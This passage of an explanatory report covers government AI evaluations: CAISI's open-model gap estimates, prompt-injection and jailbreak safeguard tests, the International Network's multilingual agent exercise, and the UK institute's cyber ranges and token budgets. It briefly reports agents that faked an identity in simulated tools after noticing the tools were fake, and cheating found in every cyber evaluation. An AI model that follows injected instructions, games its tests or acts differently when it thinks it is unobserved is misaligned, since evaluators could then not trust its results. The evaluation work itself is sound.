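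In *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, Brand and Lambert (2026) attribute the large Elo gap to the same three benchmarks. They object that CAISI extrapolated one score, keeps another benchmark private and scored the third, ARC-AGI-2, differently from the public leaderboard. The different scoring probably has little effect on the gaps between models. A reader's comment under *how far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs the coding benchmark WeirdML, gives official scores of 85% for GPT-5.5 and about 69% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both are about six points above CAISI's figures, so the gap between the two models is about the same either way.

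The privacy of PortBench is a more serious problem. Outsiders can't check it for faulty tasks, and OpenAI's audits found many in public tests from the SWE-bench family. In May CAISI promised a detailed description of the benchmark, but the July report describes it in only two sentences. The Chinese developers never received the tasks, but CAISI tested the American models through cloud interfaces, so the American companies could in principle have seen them. There is no evidence that any of these companies used the tasks for training.

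CAISI says in its defence that it committed to its suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. This is a strong answer to the charge of cherry-picking, although CAISI cites no dated document that would let others confirm it. Committing in advance also doesn't show that the suite was a good choice. The September 2025 evaluation had already found that DeepSeek was furthest behind in software engineering and cyber tasks, and CAISI has since added harder tests in both areas. It may have added them only because the old tests were becoming too easy for the best models.

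Its other argument is contamination, meaning that DeepSeek's training data may have included public test questions. The model would then score higher on those than on a test it could not have seen. *how far behind are open models* supports this with results from 17 benchmarks. It measures the time between a closed model first passing a given score and an open model doing so, usually in steps of five points. Open models were 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Evaluators often run private tests through outside hosting companies, whose faults might explain part of that difference. Such faults can't explain CAISI's result, because CAISI hosted the models itself.

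The software tests also fit the contamination argument. DeepSeek V4 was 5 points behind Claude Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-bench Verified and 16 points behind on PortBench. But SWE-bench Verified has so many faulty tasks that the best models score close together near the top, and American models have memorised parts of it too. DeepSeek V4 was 14 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which is public, so it may also be weaker at long agent tasks, whether or not it has seen the questions.

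The scaffold could have affected CAISI's results. Brand and Lambert complain that CAISI runs every model in a simple loop with a fixed budget, whereas developers train their models in products such as Claude Code. Against the low scores on porting, they cite Bun, a program for running JavaScript, which has been ported from the language Zig to Rust with a million changed lines of code. Better scaffolds would raise American models' scores too, but Epoch AI found that weaker models are more sensitive to the scaffold, so CAISI's loop may have lowered DeepSeek V4's scores more than GPT-5.5's.

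### Narrower gaps elsewhere

Public rankings show smaller gaps. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which also uses item response theory to combine many benchmarks, puts the best open-weight models three months behind on average. *How far behind is open-source AI* matches each open model with the earliest closed model that had the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* gives a second government estimate for cyber skills. The table shows the gaps in months.

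| Source | Basis | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Its own selection of benchmarks | 2 | – |
| *How far behind is open-source AI* | Artificial Analysis index | 2.2 | 3.4 |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | 5 | 4 |
| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | – | 4 |
| CAISI | All domains | 8 | 6 |

CAISI and the UK institute independently matched GLM-5.2's cyber skills to Claude Opus 4.6, which makes that estimate the most trustworthy in the table. (The UK institute thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.)

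CAISI's two overall estimates are harder to reconcile. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 scored within about two points of each other on seven of the eight benchmarks they share, and GLM-5.2 was seven points ahead on the eighth. Yet CAISI matched DeepSeek V4 to a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 to one from December 2025. Part of that difference may be real, but CAISI also dropped ARC-AGI-2 and added ExploitBench between the two evaluations, so an estimate in months probably depends a good deal on the choice of benchmarks.

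A single ability score also hides which skills a model lacks. Lambert (2026) made this criticism of single-number comparisons in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, shortly before the DeepSeek evaluation. The formula assumes that the better of two models is better at everything. The July results fit this assumption poorly even within the cyber domain, where Anthropic's Mythos Preview was more than 16 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench but about 5 points behind it on CTF-Archive-Diamond.

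CAISI partly answered the criticism in July by fitting a separate scale for cyber skills, on which GLM-5.2 was four months behind instead of six. A separate scale for each domain would be more useful than one overall figure. An eight-month lag is a fair estimate for DeepSeek V4 on unfamiliar puzzles and long agent tasks in a simple scaffold, but it is much too long for mathematics and science.

### The cost comparison

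CAISI also found that DeepSeek V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. The comparison covers only tasks that both models solved and uses the developers' list prices, not what CAISI paid for its servers. It leaves out ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini's run, and PortBench because the method can't yet handle partial scores.

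You can't tell from list prices alone which model costs less per task. The agent in the earlier example would cost about $1.33 at DeepSeek's prices and $2.22 at GPT-5.4 mini's, if all rereading comes from the cache. DeepSeek V4 costs more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 mini for new input but only a fifth as much for cached input. The models also use different numbers of tokens for the same task.

The weak point of CAISI's cost comparison is that it used only one American model, GPT-5.4 mini. CAISI excluded the others because they did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. This comparison makes sense for a buyer who wants the cheapest adequate model. The cost difference is much larger against a former frontier model. AISI compared DeepSeek V4 with Claude Opus 4.5, which performed about as well on AISI's short cyber tasks. On tasks that both models solved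 every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 cost $0.28, again at list prices.

The May finding favoured the Chinese model, whereas in September 2025 NIST had reported that an American model was 35% cheaper on average than DeepSeek's best. CAISI evidently publishes results that don't suit Lutnick's message.

### Testing safeguards

The July report also covers security and safeguards. CAISI ran the capability tests on GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards, such as filters outside the model, switched off. For the safeguard tests, it used the public versions of the American models. It added no filters to GLM-5.2 in either set of tests, since people who host the model themselves get it without any.

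In one private test, an agent works with simulated email, calendar entries and documents in which CAISI has hidden malicious instructions. CAISI used 31 publicly known attacks, four harmful goals and three places to hide the instructions. For each model and each combination of goal and hiding place, it found the most effective attack using a development set, then measured that attack's success on separate test cases.

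None of the public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. An automated system also tailored attacks to each model, and GLM-5.2 withstood these for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American models. DeepSeek's models had done far worse in 2025, when agents based on the most secure of them were 12 times more likely than agents based on American models to follow malicious instructions.

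GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). But it never refused to develop an attack in ten ExploitBench tasks that had no stated malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. Because anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals, CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2.

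### Publications since August 2026

CAISI appears to have published no new model evaluations since the joint assessment of Kimi K3 in July, which it updated on 12 August. That month, according to the Associated Press, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports.

The centre, now called CAISSI, still works on test methods. In October the data company Scale AI presented DualChem, a held-out set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. Scale tested about 30 models on it and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have harmful uses (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*). On 24 November the centre asked for public comment on a draft guide to measuring uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model's help than alone (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven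 Uplift* (2026)).

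## One test run by several countries: the International Network's joint exercises

CAISI and the UK institute reached the same estimate of GLM-5.2's cyber skills, although each used its own tasks and budgets. If their estimates had differed, it would have been hard to tell which choices had caused the difference. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science runs joint exercises to find out how much such choices matter. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

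The first exercise took place that same month and the second in February 2025. According to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which aimed to improve testing in different languages. The exercise used conversational tasks and a single LLM judge. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the early exercises showed that small changes in method can have a large effect on results.

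The third exercise, in July 2025, was the largest and tested agents. Every member except the US took part. Singapore led a strand on data leaks and fraud, and the UK led one on hacking. The institutes were more interested in the methods than in the scores, and they did not name the models.

### Leaks and fraud in nine languages

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. Most came from seven public benchmarks, and Kenya wrote ten new tasks about fraud. In some tasks the user asks for something harmful, such as a fake passport, and the agent should refuse. In others the request is harmless, but a file the agent has to read contains an instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The rest are harmless requests with a pitfall, such as posting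 a list of tweets when one contains a password.

Few public safety tests for agents existed, so the institutes rewrote some chat questions as orders, changing "How can I do this" to "Do this for me". They also gave the agents 132 simulated tools, which returned plausible output without sending real emails or moving real money.

Singapore ran two agents, a larger closed model and a smaller open-weight one, on its Moonshot evaluation software, once for each language. The other institutes translated the tasks and marked the results. This strand therefore shows how scores vary with the language and with who marked the results, but not whether two institutes would get the same score if each ran the same test.

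The larger agent behaved safely in 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller one averaged 23%, ranging from 14% to 35%. Some pass rates in the second exercise had reached about 99%. That exercise used different models and tasks, so the drop is only weak evidence that models are less safe as agents than in conversation.

Together, the two models passed about 40% of tasks in English, slightly more than in the other languages. This was due to the larger model, as the smaller one passed 35% in French and only 24% in English. Such differences are hard to interpret with 156 tasks, each run once. For example, the larger model scored 57.1% in English and 47.4% in Farsi, but the unpaired 95% interval for that gap runs from about −1 to 21 points. A paired comparison could be more precise, but it requires the results for each task.

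The pass rate also mixes safety with skill. An agent failed a harmless task if it refused or could not operate the tools, and about 30% of the harmless tasks in English failed because the agent could not operate the tools. In Farsi, poor skills sometimes made the agents look safer. Injected instructions worked less often than in English, which the Canadian annotators attributed to the agents being worse at carrying out instructions in Farsi. The annotators expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

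Some agents noticed the tools were fake. One made up an identity and applied for a US social security number with it, then remarked that such simulations should be used responsibly. The annotators counted at least seven cases like this in English. It is unclear what these agents would have done if they had believed the tools were real.

### Translating tasks and tools

Translating the tasks was fairly simple, but the tools were harder because they consist of code. The institutes agreed to follow local programming habits for each language, so they translated the names of tools and variables only where local programmers would, and kept keywords in English.

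The translators also adapted the content. For Hindi, Singapore replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money and changed some bank account numbers from the European IBAN format to India's UPI system. For Farsi, Canada used a machine translation that one native speaker corrected and another reviewed. The reviewers found the work tiring because Farsi runs right to left and the surrounding code runs left to right.

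One common error was to translate a name in the task but not in the tool that had to look it up. The tool then found nothing, and the agent failed because of the translation. In one Hindi task, the translation was consistent, but the agent turned the Hindi names into English, which the tool did not recognise. The institutes checked the translations by hand but could not test every translated function. Some of the differences between languages therefore reflect the quality of the translation, and a single run per language is not enough to separate these from differences in the agent's ability.

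### Checking the LLM judges against people

The pass rates above are based on human annotators' judgements. Two LLM judges, a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one, also marked the same attempts, and the institutes counted how often each disagreed with the humans about pass or fail. The larger judge disagreed in 23% of cases on average (15% to 36% depending on the language), and the smaller one in 28% (23% to 41%). Disagreement was highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

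In most languages the judges were more lenient than the human annotators. When an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the annotators failed it for partial compliance, but some judges passed it because the harm was incomplete. In another case a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges labelled the request harmless. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the annotators, and in Farsi the smaller judge was too lenient on fraud but mostly too strict on leaks.

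How often a judge disagrees with humans doesn't determine how wrong its overall score is. Suppose humans pass 46 of 100 attempts and the judge disagrees on 23. If the judge wrongly passes 17 and wrongly fails 6, it reports a pass rate of 57%. If its errors were evenly balanced, its score would be almost right even though it misjudged nearly a quarter of the attempts.

Some of the disagreement probably came from the annotators rather than the judges. Annotators sometimes disagreed about the same attempt, for example on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some also marked unclear cases as impossible to assess, while others made a decision anyway.

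The Korean institute tested six open-weight models of different sizes, using only LLM judges to assess the results. Larger models were generally safer, but the larger version of one model did worse than the smaller version on fraud. The institute could not tell whether the model or the judge was responsible. France noticed that the judge prompt asked whether each task was malicious, which the testers already knew. It wrote a new prompt without that question, which removes one source of error, but tried it only as a proof of concept.

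In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, its guidance for outside evaluators. It advises them to compare every judge with human marks on a representative sample, and suggests using several judges or marking guides and measuring their agreement. It also mentions prediction-powered inference, a way to correct a judge's score. The judge marks a large set of answers, and people and the judge both mark a smaller set. The evaluator then adds the average difference on the smaller set (human mark minus judge mark) to the judge's score on the large set.

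With the numbers from the example, the judge passes 57% of 1,000 attempts. On another 100 attempts, its pass rate is 11 points higher than the human one, so the corrected score is 46%. The standard error is

√(Var(judge)/1000 + Var(human − judge)/100) = √(0.245/1000 + 0.218/100) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. The 100 human marks on their own would have given 5.0 points, so the judge's thousand marks added almost nothing. A judge that disagreed with people in only 5% of cases (four too lenient, one too strict) would bring the standard error down to 2.7 points, which would otherwise take more than 300 human marks. Judges as unreliable as those in the exercise save little human work if the evaluator wants an unbiased score.

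### Two hacking tests under changed settings

In the cybersecurity strand, the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two open models, E and F, on two sets of capture-the-flag tasks. Cybench has 40 professional-level tasks, and Intercode has 79 tasks, which proved much easier. The standard set-up allowed ten attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt, set the temperature to 0.7, and gave the models tools for running shell commands and Python. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

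| Setting | Values tried | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.55, 0.85, 1.0, 1.15 | Model E got worse at high temperatures; little effect on Model F |
| Number of attempts | 1 to 10 | Uncertainty fell up to about 5 attempts, then levelled off |
| Token budget | 5 million; smaller budgets simulated | Almost no gain from doubling |
| Prompt | Two versions with more guidance on reasoning | No significant effect |
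| Tools | No Python tool; no shell tools | No significant effect on success |

Success rates depended far more on the benchmark than on any of these settings. In the prompt comparison, run at a temperature of 1.0, Model E with the standard prompt succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench. Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%, respectively.

On Intercode, Model E's average score fell by 39% between the lowest and highest temperatures, while the number of different tool calls it made more than doubled, so trying more approaches evidently did not help. Model F was probably less sensitive because its other sampling settings excluded unlikely words at any temperature. The report's closing summary swaps the two models, attributing the decline to Model F, and UK AISI's own summary repeats the error. The correct version matters to anyone following the institutes' advice to find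 each model's best settings on a few tasks before the full test.

Running out of tokens doesn't prove that an agent needed a larger budget. Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, yet it solved hardly any more tasks with 5 million tokens. It kept repeating plans that had already failed. Model F often gave up early. Both models found nearly all their solutions within a million tokens. These were open models from mid-2025, however, and the institutes warn that a low limit could make more capable agents look weaker than they are.

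Removing a tool had little effect on success because the agents found other ways to do the same thing. Without the Python tool, for example, they started Python from the shell. But this took many more tokens. On Intercode, Model E used about 13 times as many and Model F about 120 times as many. An evaluator who looked only at success rates would have missed this difference, and with a low token limit, removing the tool would probably have lowered the scores.

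The test needed repeated attempts, and ten were enough. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E did the same on 39. A single run would have recorded each of those tasks as either a success or a failure. Beyond five attempts, most of the remaining uncertainty came from the small number of tasks, as the formula for repeated runs predicts.

Faults in the test caused some of the failures. One Intercode prompt referred to "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a download that the sandbox could not reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such environment problems in 13% of Model E's failed cases and 40% of Model F's. The agents could still have solved these tasks in other ways, so the faults don't explain all of those failures,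 but the true success rates may be higher than reported.

All three institutes used the same benchmarks, including CAISI's version of Cybench, which is based on the Inspect Evals port. Their scores could therefore have matched exactly and still contained these errors. The institutes ran the standard set-up to make sure they were testing the same way, but the results section pools their runs and doesn't show how closely their scores matched. The exercise is therefore better evidence of which settings matter than of how well one government can reproduce another's result.

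METR (2024) had already proposed a rule for faults like the misnamed file. Evaluators may correct a spurious failure even during the final test, either by fixing the cause and rerunning the task or by counting the attempt as a success. If a failure reflects a real weakness of the agent, they should try to overcome the weakness on separate development tasks, not during the final test.

### The Network's procedure for using an existing test

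The 2026 guidance is narrower than the exercise. It covers automated tests that others have built, mainly multiple-choice and open-ended questions. Agent tests are out of scope, though the Network considers much of the advice useful for them.

An evaluator should first write down why it is testing and what ability it wants to measure. A question like "Can the model answer graduate-level science questions?" is precise enough to guide the choice of benchmark and to limit what the evaluator can claim afterwards. The evaluator then surveys the public benchmarks and vets the candidates by reading some of the items and checking that they are neither too easy nor too hard for the model. It also checks for contamination and whether a human baseline and published scores are available.

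The protocol comes next and fixes the items, prompts, settings and scoring. The Network wants scoring to be identical for all models, but prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to measure the best each model can do. This is a sensible answer to the dispute over standard scaffolds, since evaluators can adapt how each model produces its answers and still score them all the same way.

The guidance on elicitation draws on UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, which asks researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study and report both the changes that helped and those that did not. The protocol cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Gains of that size explain why the Network warns against both tuning too little and tuning on the items that count towards the final score.

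Evaluators should give the code a version number and build it from separate parts, so that they can replace a model or a scorer without rewriting the rest. They should start with small runs and move to the full test only once these work. They should keep complete logs, including the LLM judge's, and record the model version, hosting provider and settings. The last step is debugging, partly by reading transcripts, though the Network expects it to continue throughout the test.

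The debugging advice includes comparing a model's results on an exploratory set with the developer's published score to detect bad hosting, but the suggested two to five items are too few. A healthy model that would score 80% gets three or fewer out of five right about a quarter of the time. A faulty version that would score 60% gets at least four right about a third of the time. Five questions can reveal a model that returns gibberish, but comparing scores with published ones requires a much larger sample.

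### What the three-way split costs

Before tuning, evaluators should divide the benchmark into three separate sets: an exploratory set to see how the model behaves, a tuning set to try out prompts and settings, and an evaluation set that they don't look at during tuning. They should report only the score on the evaluation set. The Network suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the reported score.

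On a benchmark with 200 items, that could mean 4 items for exploration, 146 for tuning and 50 for the final score. The table shows the precision of a 70% score, using the usual standard error for one run. The last row reverses the Network's proportions.

| Exploratory items | Tuning items | Reported items | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 200 | 3.2 | 64–76% |
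| 4 | 146 | 50 | 6.5 | 57–83% |
| 4 | 156 | 40 | 7.2 | 56–84% |
| 4 | 50 | 146 | 3.8 | 63–77% |

If two models both score around 70%, an unpaired comparison on the 50 reported items would need a difference of about 18 points to be significant, compared with 9 points on all 200 items. Repeated runs would recover only part of the lost precision.

The benefit of the split depends on how much tuning the evaluator does. Suppose it tries 20 equally good prompts on all 200 items, and the within-question variance is 0.05. Each prompt's score then has a standard deviation of about √(0.05/200) ≈ 1.6 points from chance. The best of the 20 scores is on average 1.9 standard deviations too high, so an evaluator who reports it overstates the model's ability by about 3 points. That is less than the precision lost by reporting on only 50 items.

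The bias always raises the model's score, though, and it can be much larger if someone rewrites a scaffold after studying why it failed on particular tasks. It is therefore worth setting some items aside for tuning. But the Network's percentages make little sense for a benchmark of this size, and a footnote in the guidance says that they are a rule of thumb and that the absolute size of the sets matters more. If the tuning consists of fixing misunderstood instructions and choosing between a few prompts, 50 items should be enough, and the other 146 can be used for the reported score.

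Splitting a benchmark also makes scores harder to compare. The developer's published result usually covers the whole benchmark, and two institutes that separately divide it at random will report scores on different questions. Under the guidance, evaluators should document their split. For joint tests, the Network's members would do better to agree on one split.

### NIST's draft and the comments on it

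The Network based much of its guidance on NIST AI 800-2, a draft that CAISI released on 30 January 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the draft into three parts, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The Network adopted the draft's principles of comparability, realistic conditions and cost control. It added more advice on elicitation for outside evaluators but left out the interpretation of results, which the draft covers in its third part.

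*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST's draft recommends automated benchmarks for structured tasks with verifiable answers, and describes them as less suitable for subjective tasks or work that involves people. The draft also recommends that evaluators report uncertainty and claim no more than a benchmark can support. It describes whether to allow internet access as an especially important decision, because a model with access may look up the answers.

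The draft covers agents as well as plain models, and the most detailed public comment was about agents. Princeton University researchers wanted reliability to be a separate design principle. Besides repeated runs, they asked for tests with reworded instructions and deliberate technical faults, and for reports on how serious an agent's failures are. In their own study, agents often coped with a broken interface but failed when somebody phrased the same request differently. They also found that errors in an answer key distort measures of a model's confidence, because a model that is confidently right looks overconfident when the key is wrong.

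Other groups were more concerned with how people would use the results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to consider readers without technical training and tests that serve as a basis for certification, because insurers and regulators increasingly rely on evaluations. In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), civil rights organisations welcomed the draft and proposed ways to expand it. CAISI did not plan to publish the comments, so the public sees only those the commenters released.

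NIST had not finished the document by July 2026, when the Network still cited it as an initial draft. In August, NIST published a draft of a separate framework, AI 200-2, for organisations that want to design their own evaluations (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026).

### What to drop when money is short

Neither document explains what an evaluator with little money should give up first. NIST asked commenters which practices matter most. The Network's members had listed the same question as unsolved after a 2025 meeting (UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*). The July guidance doesn't answer that question or settle whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice.

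France's evaluation institute, INESIA, has offered a partial answer, summarised in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). INESIA says evaluators should first ask which decision their work will inform and what result would change it, then start with light tests and run deeper ones only if the light tests find something. This approach is close to the UK institute's early plan for testing before a release and depends just as heavily on the light tests.

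The 2025 exercise suggests more specific ways to reduce the work. An evaluator could stop at five attempts per task and test fewer variations of the prompt, because neither change would have altered the main results for the two hacking agents. It should be more reluctant to cut the human check of an LLM judge or the search for broken tasks, since those checks found errors that more runs of the same test would have repeated.

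## Scaling up cyber evaluations: the UK institute's simulated networks

The hacking tests in the joint exercise were sets of separate puzzles, each with one flag to find. The UK institute's own cyber tests used to be similar. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the institute began in 2023 by questioning models in a chat, moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, and then added simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. It made the tests harder each time to keep pace with the models.

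### From puzzles to a company network

The institute still runs its 96 puzzles, which are divided into four levels. Those on the top level normally require ten years' experience in cybersecurity, and no model could solve one before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts.

The institute compares the difficulty of puzzles by how long a human expert needs to solve them. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing* explains that staff timed experts on more than a third of the puzzles and used experts' estimates for the rest. Only six puzzles take experts eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, so the suite can hardly measure stronger models.

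Puzzles also test one skill at a time, whereas an attack on a company takes dozens of steps across many machines. The institute therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to take full control of it. The institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. SpecterOps, a security company, helped design and build the institute's ranges (simulated networks), as the institute acknowledges on SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI*.

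Software checks which steps the agent has completed, so nobody has to mark the attempts by hand. But somebody still has to check how an agent got its score, because the institute found cheating in all its cyber evaluations. In the standard test, each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each.

AISI calculates that 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $46 with GLM-5.2 at list prices. Ten attempts with Opus therefore cost about $850, which is cheap compared with the five months of work on the institute's later Zero Energy network.

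### Counting steps as well as complete attacks

Counting only complete attacks would have given every model before Mythos Preview a score of zero, whereas counting steps distinguishes between them. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, averaged 16 steps and never completed the attack. In April 2026, Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and completed the attack in three of ten attempts.

An average can hide large differences between attempts. Mythos Preview's three complete attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so the other seven averaged about 18, not far ahead of Opus. The steps also don't necessarily take equal effort, so reaching step 22 doesn't mean a model is twice as good as one that reaches step 11.

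Because the steps form a chain, an agent that gets stuck on one can't be tested on the later ones. This happened on the institute's second range, Cooling Tower, which focuses on operational technology, the systems that control industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the range's ordinary office-IT sections and failed to complete it, so the result revealed little about the model's ability to attack industrial systems. The step count also doesn't show whether an agent stopped because it lacked a hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

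A month later, the institute reported on a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three. Ten attempts give only a rough success rate, and the 95% Wilson interval for six successes is 31% to 83%. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, a gap at least as large as that between three and six successes in ten attempts would occur by chance 37% of the time. The first complete solutions of Cooling Tower are better evidence of improvement.

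### How the token budget changes the score

An agent's score on these tests depends heavily on how many tokens it may use. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes an experiment in which AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, tested models released in or before November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Agents also had a tool that condensed earlier parts of the conversation, because no model's context window can hold 50 million tokens.

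Newer models kept improving with token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual, while older ones gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On average, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

Further gains therefore soon require far more tokens. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings of the token budget, or about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the next 25 points would take 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

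An attempt with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but an evaluator needs many tasks and several attempts at each, so the total adds up. Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This is high with a very small budget because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to agents that are hopelessly stuck. The budget with the lowest cost per success is sensible for estimating what an attack would cost, but it can be too low for finding out whether a model can do a task at all.

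### A curve instead of a single score

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting a curve of scores over a range of budgets. For a pass-or-fail task, the score at budget *t* is the share of attempts that succeeded within *t* tokens. If an agent makes five attempts, succeeding after 3, 12 and 40 million tokens and failing twice, its score is 20% at 5 million tokens, 40% at 20 million and 60% at 50 million. All three scores are correct, so readers need to know the budget to interpret any one of them.

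The study covers seven benchmarks, including 71 of the institute's puzzles and The Last Ones, with five attempts per task. For five benchmarks from other fields, the researchers compared the largest budget that evaluators commonly use with an even larger one:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
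| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The small gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are partly due to small increases in the token budget. HealthBench is the clearest case where extra tokens don't help, since a budget more than 600 times larger made almost no difference. Extra tokens seem to help most when an agent can check its work and try again, as it usually can in hacking.

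On the puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million, but this is weaker evidence because one extra step in a single attempt can be enough for a model to count as improving. McFadyen and colleagues count a model as still improving if its score rises by at least 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, measured over the last doubling of the budget. With five attempts at 32 steps, one extra step in one attempt adds about 0.6 points to the score. If that step comes in the second half of the budget, the rate is about 2 points per tenfold increase.

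Newer models improved mainly by solving harder tasks and succeeding more consistently, and less by using fewer tokens. A small token budget can therefore hide much of the difference between an old model and a new one.

### When old results need a rerun

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model finished The Last Ones with less than 30 million tokens, but the institute had stopped GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 at 10 million. Both models would probably have failed with 100 million as well, but their scores at 10 million don't show that. Comparing those scores with Mythos Preview's average at 100 million would be unfair.

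An evaluator with complete logs can compare the older and newer models at 10 million tokens without new runs, by reading the newer model's score at that point. This works if the agent doesn't change its plan according to how much budget remains. Comparing the models at the higher budget requires rerunning the older one, because the evaluator can't extend an old attempt that stopped at 10 million. For some older models, the institute ran five attempts of up to 100 million tokens, in addition to 10 or 15 shorter ones.

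The institute keeps the 2.5-million-token limit for tracking progress on its puzzles because a fixed limit makes results from different years comparable, and without it the best models solve nearly everything. But a low limit evidently understates both what the best models can do and how quickly they are improving. The institute estimates how long a human would need for puzzles that a model can solve 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased that estimate from about 2 hours to 14 and made the past year's trend about 60% steeper. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, since the longest puzzle takes an expert 12 hours.

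Comparing token limits also requires knowing how each evaluator counts tokens. The British limits cover everything a model reads and writes, while CAISI's weighted count gives rereading very little weight. The agent in the earlier example of CAISI's method used 592,000 weighted tokens, but 20.1 million by the British count. A British limit of 100 million is therefore effectively less than 100 times CAISI's limit of 1 million.

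### The joint test of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes used The Last Ones together in July 2026 to test Kimi K3, a new model from Moonshot. They also ran ExploitBench, the set of 41 browser vulnerabilities that CAISI had ported to Inspect. Their results for The Last Ones fit between those from the institute's earlier tests:

| Model | Average step reached (of 32) | Complete attempts |
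|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | none reported |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview (April version) | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Best US models in July | 28.5 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

Without its one successful attempt, Kimi K3 would have averaged about 15 steps. The 95% interval for its success rate runs from 2% to 40%. One success shows that the model can carry out the whole attack, but an attacker could not count on it to succeed.

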